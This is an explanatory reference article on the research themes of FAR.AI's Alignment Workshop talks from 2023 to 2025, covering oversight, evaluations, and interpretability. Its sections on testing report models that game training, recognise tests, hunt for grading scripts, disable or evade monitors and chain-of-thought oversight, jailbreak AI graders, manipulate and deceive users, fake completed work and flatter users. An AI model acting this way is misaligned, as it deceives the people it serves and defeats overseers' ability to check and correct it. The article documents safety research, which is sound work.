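# Research themes in FAR.AI's Alignment Workshop talks, 2023 to 2025

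## What are the Alignment Workshops, and how did the mix of subjects change?

The Alignment Workshops are invitation-only meetings on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. Researchers from AI companies, universities, governments and non-profits meet for a day or two, usually just before or during a large machine learning conference. They give talks and debate alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Six workshops took place between February 2023 and December 2025. FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit founded in 2022, runs the workshops and posts many of the talks online, often with transcripts.

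*Alignment Workshop talks* (Ngo, 2023) lists researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Cambridge and New York University as co-organisers of the first workshop, in San Francisco. FAR.AI did not start the series but hosted the second workshop, in New Orleans, which drew 149 people according to *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (Tan, 2024). The funder Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $166,500 for the New Orleans workshop, according to Good Ventures. Attendance has roughly quadrupled since the first meeting.

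| Workshop | Dates | Attendance | Conference alongside | Published talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 27–28 February 2023 | 80 | none | 26 |
| New Orleans | 10–11 December 2023 | 149 | NeurIPS | 35 |
| Vienna | 21 July 2024 | 129 | ICML | 18 |
| Santa Cruz ("Bay Area") | 24–25 October 2024 | 160 | none | 26 |
| Singapore | 23 April 2025 | over 150 | ICLR | 29 |
| San Diego | 1–2 December 2025 | over 300 | NeurIPS | 32 |

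The series continued in 2026. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting of more than 200 people in March, and a workshop in Seoul followed in July.

### Who attends and who picks the speakers

People who want to attend or speak fill in a form linked from FAR.AI's *Events* page. *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026), a newcomer's account of the London meeting, says the form asked for past experience, goals for the event and the people the applicant hoped to meet. It also reports that roughly 15% of applicants from the newcomer's research fellowship, which was itself hard to get into, were invited.

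FAR.AI names a programme committee for each of the last four workshops. At meetings of this kind, the committee normally chooses the speakers. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's co-founder and chief executive, sat on all four committees, but the other members changed almost completely from one workshop to the next. Vienna's committee included Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind and Nitarshan Rajkumar, a co-founder of the UK government's AI safety institute. San Diego's included Adam Kalai of OpenAI and Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in AI. Committee members often speak at the workshops too, and four of San Diego's five gave talks that are on the public list.

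So the programme reflects what a small, changing group thought was worth presenting to an invited audience. It is a fair guide to what well-connected safety researchers wanted to discuss, but a much weaker guide to what the whole field was working on.

### Gleave's four parts and the six themes

In New Orleans, Gleave divided the field into four research directions, and the organisers built the workshop around them. In *AGI Safety*, Gleave (2023) described oversight as the problem of telling an AI system what good behaviour looks like. The problem has two parts, because a system may understand what a person wants but not try to provide it, or may try to provide it but misunderstand what the person wants. Robustness means that the system keeps doing the right thing when inputs are unfamiliar or designed to cause trouble. Gleave added that robustness is useless without oversight, because a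 robust system with the wrong goal will reliably do the wrong thing.

Gleave expected developers to need some trial and error to get both right, though in an optimistic scenario they would succeed the first time. Gleave gave this as the reason for interpretability, which lets researchers see how and why a model fails so that they can fix it. The fourth direction was governance, by which Gleave meant technical safety standards, the spread of good practice, and a way to ensure that every developer follows it.

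Testing models is not one of Gleave's four subjects, but seven months later it had its own heading in the organisers' report, *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024). That report adds dangerous capability evaluations and "Guaranteed Safe AI" to Gleave's four. The sections below use these six subjects, slightly widened, as themes.

- Oversight covers ways for people to supervise AI systems, above all scalable oversight: methods, often using AI assistance, that let people judge AI work they could not reliably judge alone.
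- Interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by looking inside it. Mechanistic interpretability, the best-known branch, tries to work out the actual computations.
- Robustness, or adversarial robustness, is how well a model's safeguards hold when someone tries to defeat them, for instance with a jailbreak, an input that makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent.
- Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves.
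- Guarantees stands for guaranteed safe AI, a family of proposals for systems with quantitative or proved safety guarantees.
- Governance takes in laws, standards, institutions and company rules.

### The published talks by theme

The figures below are this reference's own count, in which each published talk has one main theme, judged from its title or, if the title is vague, from the organisers' reports. The titles come from FAR.AI's session pages, *New Orleans Alignment Workshop*, *Vienna Alignment Workshop*, *Bay Area Alignment Workshop*, *Singapore Alignment Workshop* and *San Diego Alignment Workshop*. *San Francisco Alignment Workshop* groups 19 short talks from the first meeting into two entries, so the count for that meeting uses Ngo's fuller list.

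| Main theme | San Francisco, Feb 2023 | New Orleans, Dec 2023 | Vienna, Jul 2024 | Santa Cruz, Oct 2024 | Singapore, Apr 2025 | San Diego, Dec 2025 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 17 |
| Interpretability | 5 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 23 |
| Robustness | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 22 |
| Evaluations | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 28 |
| Guarantees | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
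| Governance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| Other | 13 | 15 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 58 |
| Total | 26 | 35 | 18 | 26 | 29 | 32 | 166 |
| Robustness and evaluations together | 15% | 17% | 22% | 35% | 41% | 47% | 30% |

The combined share of talks on robustness and evaluations rose with every workshop, from 15% to 47%. The share on interpretability fell from 20% in 2023 to 8% in 2025.

Part of the rise in robustness and evaluations reflects a fall in "other", which shrank from half the programme in San Francisco to a fifth in San Diego. Early talks more often covered general questions, such as what might go wrong, which research directions exist and whether to take human-level AI seriously. Excluding "other" changes the timing of the rise. Among talks with one of the six themes, robustness and evaluations made up about 30% at both 2023 workshops and 33% in Vienna, then 53% in Santa Cruz, 60% in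 Singapore and 58% in San Diego. On that measure, most of the change happened between July and October 2024, and the share has been fairly flat since.

### Coding rules

Many talks could go under more than one heading, and some of the rules for them are debatable.

Talks on safety cases count as evaluations. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and tests supply much of the evidence. Stephen Casper's two talks on capability evaluations also count as evaluations, although the organisers put both in robustness sessions. Two talks built around benchmarks of AI hacking ability, by Daniel Kang in Singapore and Dawn Song in San Diego, are included too.

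Robustness includes the security of AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf) and of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. Oversight includes lie detectors, AI code review and monitors that read a model's written reasoning, since each helps people check what a model is doing. Interpretability includes influence functions, which trace a model's output to the training examples behind it, and a San Francisco talk on datamodels, a related technique.

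Shayne Longpre's two talks, on protecting and organising outside testers, fall under governance. Yoshua Bengio's three keynotes fall under guarantees. A Santa Cruz talk called "Formal Verification is Overrated" also falls under guarantees, because the talks are grouped by subject, regardless of the speaker's position.

"Other" includes talks on preference learning (working out what people want from their choices or ratings), threat models and multi-agent work, as well as opening remarks and panels. It also includes talks on AI control, except for one on safety cases for control.

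About twenty of the 166 talks could reasonably go under a different theme. Counting control as a kind of oversight would add one oversight talk at each of the last three workshops. Moving Casper's talks to robustness would not change the combined share for robustness and evaluations, which already includes them. The treatment of safety cases matters more. Without talks on safety cases, the combined share drops from 41% to 34% in Singapore and from 47% to 44% in San Diego, though both remain well above the 2023 share.

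### What distorts the count

The public lists leave out some talks, particularly on governance. *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (Tan, 2024) describes five speakers in the Santa Cruz session on governance and security, but the session list includes only one of them, Kwan Yee Ng, who spoke on Chinese policy. Adding the other four would raise governance from 2 of 26 talks to 6 of 30 and lower the share on robustness and evaluations from 35% to 30%. Among themed talks, the robustness and evaluations share would still jump after Vienna, but to 43% instead of 53%.

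Talks by the same kind of speaker are missing from the list for other workshops too. The list omits an update from the UK AI Safety Institute that two speakers gave in Vienna. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) mentions three more sessions that are not listed, which were a conversation with former White House AI adviser Ben Buchanan, a panel of research funders, and a closing session with staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. People who speak for governments and companies may well be less willing to be recorded, although FAR.AI gives no reason for the gaps. Whatever the reason, the governance row is best read as a minimum.

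Singapore's list of published talks is probably not the least complete, although the totals make it look that way. *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) reports over 40 presentations, and only 29 talks are published. But the 40 includes office hours, and the report describes only 30 talks individually. Of those, only Johannes Heidecke's talk on OpenAI's plan for managing severe risks is missing from the list. The New Orleans list is nearly complete, with 35 talks listed out of 38 given.

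Each talk counts equally in the table, whether it was a keynote or a lightning talk. Singapore's five governance talks were all lightning talks of about five minutes, so the highest share in the governance row represents less than half an hour of talks. Repeat speakers also affect the shares. Casper, a researcher at MIT, spoke at five of the six workshops, and four of those talks fall in the two themes that grew. Each workshop had 18 to 35 talks, so one talk changes a theme's share by three to six percentage points.

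The meetings themselves also changed. The Vienna and Singapore workshops lasted one day, and the others lasted two. The committees changed too. Singapore's, for example, included Ponnurangam Kumaraguru of IIIT Hyderabad and had only Gleave in common with Vienna's. The workshops were also held alongside different conferences, which affects who is already in town.

Some subjects also got their own events. FAR.AI's *Past Events* page lists a workshop on guaranteed safe AI in Berkeley in April 2024, a conference on AI control in London in March 2025, and one on technical ideas for AI policy in Washington in May 2025. AI control is the study of techniques that reduce the risk from an AI system even if the system is trying to subvert them. A separate event could draw talks away from the main workshops or bring new speakers to them. Published governance talks fell from five to one after the Washington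 conference, but the drop may be due as much to talks from San Diego that weren't published. There were no talks on guarantees in San Francisco, but every workshop since has had one or two, both before and after the Berkeley event.

Some session pages give the wrong titles, and the site has swapped those of Jan Leike's San Francisco and Vienna talks. In San Francisco, while still at OpenAI, he spoke about scaling reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The site lists that transcript as Leike (2023), *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. That was the title of his Vienna talk, given after he moved to Anthropic, which the site lists as Leike (2024), *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Ngo's list and the organisers' Vienna report both give the correct titles.

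The titles of two talks by Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, have also been swapped. The New Orleans talk posted as Dragan (2023), *Optimized Misalignment*, is about what goes wrong when an AI system learns from people but has a mistaken model of how they behave. The Santa Cruz talk posted as Dragan (2024), *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, is about optimised misalignment, as Dragan tells the audience near the start. Neither swap changes the table, because both of Leike's talks are classed as oversight and both of Dragan's as "other", but a reader relying only on titles and dates would put each argument in the wrong year.

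### Comparison with published research

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) is the nearest thing to a field-wide measure. It covers 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. Silva and Oduro used language models to identify the papers mainly about AI safety from their titles and abstracts, then assign each a topic. They found 2,182 safety papers, including 160 from 2023, 580 from 2024 and 1,282 from 2025. When a second model sorted a sample as a check, its broad topic groups matched the first model's 85% of the time.

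Safety papers shifted in the same direction as the workshop talks. Interpretability fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while papers on attacks, defences, alignment training, safeguards and several kinds of testing together rose from 18% to 60%. Silva and Oduro connect the shift to the spread of chat models, which researchers could attack and constrain.

Their 60% is not comparable with the workshops' 47%, though, because the two figures measure different things. Their starting point is 2020, three years before the first workshop, and there were only 34 safety papers that year. Their growing groups also include 398 papers on alignment training, many of which would fall under "other" in the workshop count.

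Interest in a subject can grow even as its share of papers falls. Silva and Oduro's percentages work out at about 19 interpretability papers in 2020 and over 400 in 2025. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), a study of how topics emerge, counted 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability alone at three conferences in 2025, after 3.7-fold growth. At the workshops, the number of interpretability talks fell from twelve in 2023 to five in 2025. But a workshop has a fixed number of slots, so a new subject has to displace another, while conferences have accepted more papers.

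The talks and the papers differ most in their balance of topics. Over the six years, interpretability made up 35% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's study, against 14% of the workshop talks. Evaluations made up 17% of the talks, while the three closest topics in the papers (harm and trustworthiness evaluations, third-party auditing, and tests for dangerous capabilities) made up about 5%. Some of the gap in evaluations comes from the study's method, which left out the conferences' separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where a good deal of testing work appears. Some of it is probably real, because companies, government institutes and specialist non-profits do much of the testing of advanced models and often publish their own reports instead of going through conferences. The workshops invite people from these organizations, so the talks give a better view of their work than conference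 proceedings do, though a poorer view of academic interpretability.

*From Interpretability to Control* (2026) offers a smaller comparison in its review of six years of TrustNLP, a yearly workshop on trustworthy language processing. TrustNLP had no robustness papers in 2021 or 2022, then five to eight a year. Explainability, which is closely related to interpretability, had nine papers across those first two years, two in 2025 and 13 in 2026. That last increase is a good reason not to read much into Singapore's single interpretability talk.

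## How did talks on supervising and testing models change?

In 2023, speakers on oversight and evaluations mostly proposed experiments and warned of problems that future models might cause. By 2025, speakers more often reported on systems in daily use, and some of those problems had appeared. Jan Leike, for example, called for experiments in San Francisco in February 2023, and in Vienna in July 2024 he reported on experiments much like them.

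### Leike's trial with planted flaws

RLHF works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. In San Francisco, Leike said he expected it to start failing once models took on tasks too hard for people to judge reliably, and he hoped that AI could then help with the judging. He argued that evaluating work is easier than producing it. For example, finding a bug in a large body of code is hard, but confirming one that someone else has pointed out is much easier. Leike admitted exceptions in cryptography but thought the principle held very widely, including for academic research.

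It is hard to measure whether AI help works. A good test needs real tasks that people can't judge unaided, but it also needs some way to know the right answer, and tasks that hard rarely come with one. Leike's way round this was a randomised trial:

1. Take a real question and a model's answer to it. Nobody needs to know how good the answer is.
2. Have a person or a model plant a subtle flaw in a copy of the answer, which makes the copy worse than the original.
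3. Show each reviewer one version, chosen at random. Some reviewers work alone and others have AI help.
4. Compare how often the two groups find the planted flaw.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers working alone and reviewers with AI help each review 50 answers with a planted flaw and 50 originals. Those working alone find the planted flaw in 20 answers and those with help find it in 35, so help raises detection from 40% to 70%. The originals act as a check on this result. If reviewers with help also reject 30 originals, compared with 10 for those working alone, the AI may just be making people suspicious. The check is imperfect because an original can have flaws of its own.

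An audience member objected that planting a flaw can change an answer in other ways, and that reviewers might detect those other changes instead of the flaw. Leike agreed. The risk is greatest when an AI assistant reviews flaws that an AI planted, because the assistant may recognise the kind of change it would make itself. But Leike also wanted the assistant and the AI planting the flaws to be equally capable, so that the assistant could understand every flaw, and this makes the best version of the trial the most open to the objection.

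Leike already had one result showing that people found more flaws in summaries when they had model-written critiques to help them, whether a person or an AI had written the summary. He described the effect as still fairly subtle.

Leike's longer-term plan was recursive reward modelling, in which people use each AI assistant to help train the next. At level one, people train a model on tasks that they can judge unaided. At level two, they train a model on harder tasks, which they judge with the level-one model's help. For example, one model might write code while another points out bugs. He acknowledged that it is difficult to know which level a task belongs to. A model that was better at this than its supervisors could detect when they were unable to judge its work, and could then act without effective supervision.

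Leike most wanted to use this kind of supervision on AI that does alignment research. One worry is that a model would learn to write proposals that look good but have flaws nobody can find. Leike replied that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, researchers couldn't recognise each other's good ideas either. That is a fair point about honest colleagues, but work from a model trained to win approval is harder to evaluate.

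### Leike's results in 2024

In Vienna, Leike presented three experiments from his time at OpenAI. The first tested weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model's ability to learn well from a weaker supervisor. The researchers trained a small model on correct answers, had it label fresh examples, and trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They compared the larger model with a copy trained on correct answers. On standard language tasks, the larger model outperformed its supervisor, in some cases when the two models' training compute differed by a factor of ten thousand. On reward modelling, or predicting which answers people will prefer, it barely did. RLHF depends on reward models, so Leike took this as some evidence that RLHF won't scale to models smarter than the people rating them. He added that this is reasoning by analogy, because people are not small models.

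The second experiment trained critic models to find bugs. Contractors planted bugs in code written by ChatGPT and described them, and the researchers used RLHF to reward helpful criticism. The critics missed far fewer bugs than ChatGPT did, though they were tested on the same kind of planted bugs they had trained on. The more important test was whether critics helped people tell working code from broken code without running it. Leike called the verdict "a resounding 'maybe'". People did better on average with a critic, but the difference was not statistically significant.

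Prover-verifier training, the third experiment, made Leike more optimistic. It uses three models and school maths problems. An honest prover tries to solve a problem and convince a small verifier that the solution is right, a sneaky prover tries to pass off a wrong solution, and the verifier tries to tell right from wrong. Over successive rounds, people who had 45 seconds to check each solution became faster and more accurate. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, people's accuracy fell. With prover-verifier training, however, the model solved fewer problems than it could have. Leike suggested letting a model think on its own first and then write a clear solution, which his team had not tried.

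### Debate

Debate also sets one AI against another, but both sides address the judge. In the version Bowman (2023) describes in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a human judge chooses between two answers. Each of two AI debaters presents evidence for an assigned answer and earns more reward the more confident the judge is in that answer. If neither debater makes a complete case, the judge should stay at 50–50.

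Models could barely do this in 2023, so the first study used people in every role, including much of New York University's debate team. The debaters had read a long story, and the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Judges answered about 84% of questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They did about 10 percentage points better than in "consultancy", where the judge talks to a single adviser who may be arguing for the wrong answer. But after months of practice, judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions. Bowman also had early results with versions of Claude 2 as debaters and judge. Training made both the debaters more persuasive and the judge more accurate, though the judge's scores were still not great.

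By October 2024 there was more evidence from AI debaters. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, described a study in which judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. With consultancy, where the judge hears from only one adviser, judges became less accurate as the adviser got better at winning, but the AI judge in that comparison agreed with its adviser about 90% of the time. Michael's group trained a judge that was harder to persuade, and debate still did better than consultancy. Google DeepMind, however, tried other tasks with weaker models as judges and did not get positive results. Those tasks included exam questions with no text for the debaters to quote, so the earlier successes may have depended heavily on the use of stories, where a debater can prove a point with a quotation.

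Michael also doubted that debate would be enough even if it worked. A judge can check whether a system followed an instruction, but people don't always ask for what they want, and what they want may differ from what they would choose after more thought. Michael proposed "specification sandwiching", in which an AI helps someone think through their preferences and rewrite their instructions. When asked how anyone would know the new instructions were better, Michael said the person should think so afterwards, but admitted that a model could manipulate them into thinking so.

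Results on debate were still mixed in March 2026. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* summarises a talk by Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute, who found that debate can backfire when debaters exploit a judge's systematic biases. At the same meeting, Rory Greig of Google DeepMind showed that when an AI judge supplies the reward, debate can reduce reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the intended task. Both findings can hold because debate's results depend heavily on the judge. Bowman had warned in 2023 that blind spots in human judges could undermine the whole method.

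### Reviewing code and reading a model's reasoning

The practice Leike had given as an example, one model checking another's code, was routine at OpenAI by December 2025. Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, reported that an AI reviewer checks every code change proposed in the company's internal repositories, and that developers have reacted very positively. The team had to choose between a reviewer that lists every possible problem, with many false alarms, and one that flags only serious bugs but misses more. Developers ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms, so precision mattered a lot. Giving the reviewer access to the full repository also helped.

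Positive reactions are weaker evidence than a trial with planted flaws, because the AI's comments can be hard to judge. Trębacz once spent an hour investigating a comment that looked wrong before concluding it was right, and experienced engineers hired to grade comments also found the task hard. Among the risks Trębacz named is that developers may come to treat the AI's approval as proof that code is safe. Another is that the same model reviews the code and writes much of it, so the writer may learn to avoid what the reviewer catches.

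Another option is to read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, gave two reasons why this can reveal a plan to cheat or cause harm. First, a transformer, the design behind most current language models, can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces the next piece of text, so on hard enough tasks it has to write down some of its reasoning and read it back. Second, models often fail to keep information out of their reasoning even when told to.

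Korbak thought the opportunity could disappear in four ways:

- Heavy reinforcement learning may make the reasoning drift away from readable English.
- Developers may train the reasoning to look good, which teaches models to hide things.
- Other training may have the same effect indirectly.
- New designs may let models reason at length without writing anything down.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), the position paper behind the talk, has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. Korbak asked developers to measure how readable their models' reasoning is and to use the results when deciding how to train and release them. At the London workshop, Robert McCarthy of University College London warned that models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning was growing exponentially and would become a concern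 within years.

### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Speakers discussed whether people can judge a model's work (oversight) and whether its test results are meaningful (evaluations). In 2024, the main subject was tests for dangerous capabilities. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Phuong (2024) described Google DeepMind's tests of whether a model can hack, persuade, improve itself, sustain itself by earning money and running copies, and reason about its own situation. In one task, a model has to write an email containing a swear word while a monitor blocks swear words, so it succeeds only if it notices and disables the monitor.

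Phuong stressed that none of the tests was yet hard enough for a pass to justify drastic action. But scores on most tests rose by about 20% between two Gemini models released a few months apart. A few weeks of elicitation (deliberately trying to get the best performance out of a model) added roughly another 30%.

Elicitation was also a main concern for Beth Barnes of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. In *METR Updates & Research Directions*, Barnes (2024) compared models with human experts on AI research tasks and presented the results in two ways. The reassuring version showed people improving over eight hours while the model levelled off. In the alarming version, a newer model did much better when METR kept the best of many separate half-hour attempts. This second method is fair only when attempts can be scored automatically and a failed attempt has minor consequences. Barnes answered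 "Basically we can't" when asked how METR could rule out that weak elicitation was hiding a dangerous ability.

Barnes felt "pretty fine" about models that could not do what a person can do in a day. Models have since completed some tasks that take a person longer than a day. METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found that, on work with checkable answers, public models complete half of the tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours.

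Finding out what a model can do also takes more computation than it used to. In a talk summarised in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), Noam Brown of OpenAI described a hacking test on which GPT-5.5 scored 82% and its predecessor 79%. The gap looked small only because the older model had used more reasoning. The newest models keep improving past tens of millions of tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, so a test that allows too little reasoning can make a dangerous model look safe.

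### Models that recognise tests

Better elicitation does not help much if a model behaves well only because it knows it is being tested. Cotra (2023) raised this problem at the first workshop in *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge that it is an AI system and of how its developers train it and check its work. A model whose goals differ from its developers' could use that knowledge to behave well while people are in control and stop once they are not, which Cotra called "playing the training game".

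In one of Cotra's invented scenarios, a small model needs tens of thousands of training examples to learn not to manipulate users, and a huge one needs three. Perhaps larger models are easier to make safe, or perhaps they are quicker to work out what their testers want to see. In another scenario, a coding model trained under quick reviews also behaves well under much longer ones. It may have become honest, or it may have learned how thorough the company's best review is and cheat only where that review would miss it. The test results look the same either way, so Cotra also wanted evidence from inside models.

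Developers might try to keep information about tests out of the training data. Evans (2023), in *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, asked whether models could still infer such information by combining facts from separate training documents without writing out their reasoning. In one experiment, some documents stated that an invented company makes a chatbot called Pangolin, and others that Pangolin replies in German. When asked to answer as the company's chatbot, models sometimes replied in German, but only after training on about 300 rewordings of each fact. They did much worse when they had to combine two facts than when they needed only one, and larger models were not much better.

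A second experiment tested behavior closer to cheating. Evans's group trained a model on statements that a certain kind of jailbreak earns high scores from AI graders, without showing it how to use one for the task. When asked to write film reviews that would score highly, the model tried the jailbreak 4% of the time. After the researchers began rewarding high scores, the jailbreak quickly became its usual approach. The model never tried it when told that a person would grade the reviews.

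By December 2025, researchers had observed behaviour that was previously only forecast. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* summarises a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who found models searching for grading scripts, reasoning about how testers would evaluate them and changing their answers accordingly. The summary puts evaluation awareness at 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning.

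Those figures are weak evidence of a trend. The summary omits how Hobbhahn measured awareness and whether both figures come from the same tests. Researchers commonly count how often a model's written reasoning refers to a possible test. This count misses any awareness that doesn't appear in the text, and it can rise simply because a model writes more reasoning. Hobbhahn saw no clear fix that avoided the risk of hiding awareness instead of reducing it.

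Experiments that vary what a model believes about monitoring are more informative. In Seoul, Lu Wang of the University of Michigan reported that models followed developers' instructions more often when they thought someone was watching, and that the gap grew as the stated chance of being watched rose. Earlier, in London, Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University argued for tests that a model can't tell apart from real use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports more signs that the model knew it was in a test. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so this kind of monitoring, which Korbak recommended, may already be getting less reliable.

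### From predicted to observed misbehaviour

Speakers also began to report other kinds of bad behaviour that earlier talks had only predicted. In Santa Cruz, according to Tan, Micah Carroll showed that language models trained on user feedback can learn to manipulate people, and to deceive only those users whose traits suggest deception will work. At the same meeting, Barnes described a model that was supposed to train a smaller model but instead slightly altered the existing one to make it look trained.

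Evans returned in April 2025 with a less predictable result. According to *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025*, training models on insecure code made them broadly hostile, so that they encouraged self-harm and expressed Nazi sympathies in reply to innocent questions. This effect, called emergent misalignment, appeared in several models and with several kinds of training data.

Carroll and Evans both used training set up to study such failures, so their results show that the failures can happen but not how often they happen in products. Gleave gave the San Diego workshop an example from a real product, a model update that flattered users so much that the company had to withdraw it. Christopher Summerfield of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute was more sceptical about research on scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. In London, Summerfield compared this research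 with 1970s attempts to teach apes language and argued that circular methods may be misleading researchers.

### Benchmarks and risk reports

A bad test can give even an honest model a misleading score. In San Diego, Anka Reuel of Stanford presented 46 good practices for benchmarks and described three common faults: poor documentation, no way to separate real differences from noise, and questions that don't measure what they are supposed to. One example was GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice science questions. Companies cite high GPQA scores as evidence of graduate-level reasoning, which Reuel argued it does not test. Bowman had introduced GPQA in New Orleans for a different purpose, as a source of questions hard enough that a judge would need the debaters' help. At the time, GPT-4 with web search answered 39% of the questions correctly. By Reuel's talk, the figure quoted for leading models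 was 87%.

A company needs more than test scores to show that a model is safe. Anthropic's first attempt at a full argument about misalignment was a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. Bowman, by then speaking for the company, told the San Diego workshop that the report took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and examined nine ways the model might contribute to a catastrophe. The organisers describe it as the first safety case on this risk from a leading developer. Working on a real model exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed. Bowman also said that, without monitoring, current models could already "do a lot of quite scary things".

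METR has since reviewed a later Anthropic report, which claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026) tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, a reason that weakens as new models become more capable. METR judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

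### How new the results were

Most of these results were public before the talks.

| Work | First published | Workshop talk |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written critiques of summaries | June 2022 | February 2023 |
| Out-of-context reasoning | September 2023 | December 2023 |
| Debate between people | November 2023 | December 2023 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | 14 December 2023 | 10–11 December 2023 (Burns), July 2024 (Leike) |
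| DeepMind's dangerous-capability tests | March 2024 | July 2024 |
| Critic models for code | June 2024 | July 2024 |
| Prover-verifier training | July 2024 | July 2024, days later |
| Debate with trained models | September 2024 | October 2024 |
| Manipulation learned from user feedback | November 2024 | October 2024 |
| METR's AI research tasks | November 2024 | October 2024 |
| Good practices for benchmarks | November 2024 | December 2025 |
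| Emergent misalignment | February 2025 | April 2025 |
| Case for reading written reasoning | July 2025 | December 2025 |
| Anthropic's pilot sabotage report | October 2025 | December 2025 |

Only three of the fourteen were presented at the workshops before they became public, and the longest gap was about a month. So a new subject on the programme usually reflects research that was already public, and the date of a talk is a poor guide to when the work began.

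## How did talks on model internals and attacks change?

Interpretability speakers scaled back their aims between 2023 and 2025, while robustness speakers began to report some progress. Early interpretability talks were about working out the algorithms inside a model. By December 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was recommending simpler methods that help with specific safety problems. Robustness talks began with a live jailbreak and a warning that a decade of defences had mostly failed. Two years later, government testers could still break every model they tried, but some models took hours to break instead of minutes.

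### Looking for a model's source code

In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) compared a trained neural network to a compiled program without source code. Programmers write readable code, and a compiler turns it into a binary file that is very hard to read. Training produces only the equivalent of the binary, the network's parameters. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover something like the missing source code.

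Olah, who works at Anthropic, had seen this succeed in some cases. In one image-recognition network, a unit that detects cars responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Olah's group also understood the network's curve detectors well enough to write replacements by hand.

Olah's biggest worry was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. This is probably why many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Sharing neurons does little harm if the concepts rarely occur together, and a toy model fitted five concepts into two dimensions. But it makes single neurons hard to interpret, especially in language models.

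In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, given in Vienna in July 2024, Nanda (2024) showed how far a very small model could be reverse-engineered. The model had learned to add numbers modulo 113, so totals wrap around at 113 as hours do on a clock, and 100 + 50 gives 37. Nanda found that it treated each number as a rotation around a circle. Combining two rotations adds the numbers, and totals wrap around because a full turn leads back to the start. Performance collapsed when he removed the parts of the model that this explanation needed, and improved slightly when he removed everything else instead.

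For large models, Nanda's team was working on sparse autoencoders, a tool for undoing superposition. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that converts each list into a longer one and is trained to rebuild the original from it. Training penalises it for using many entries in the longer list at once. Researchers hope that each entry will stand for one concept, so that the activations for "king", for example, break down into "male" and "royalty".

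Researchers had already applied sparse autoencoders to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. One entry responded both to unsafe code and to pictures of browser security warnings. When researchers amplified the entry for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude described itself as the bridge. Nanda was optimistic, but he wanted to know whether the method would help with real problems such as jailbreaks. Gleave asked whether the workings of the largest models would be too messy for people to reason about. Nanda said he would not be very surprised either way.

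### Two criticisms in October 2024

Three months later in Santa Cruz, Geiger (2024), in *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, argued that sparse autoencoders would rarely be the best tool. A researcher who can say what concept they are looking for can collect examples of it, and a method trained on those examples will do better. To detect the concept, they can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. To control it, they can use activation steering:

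1. Run angry texts and calm texts through the model and record the activations.
2. Average each set and subtract one average from the other.
3. Add the difference to the model's activations to make its output angrier, or subtract it to make the output calmer.

The remaining use for sparse autoencoders is finding concepts nobody had thought to look for. Geiger criticized steering too, because asking a model to be angry also works and is easier. He had not yet seen a setting where steering was clearly better.

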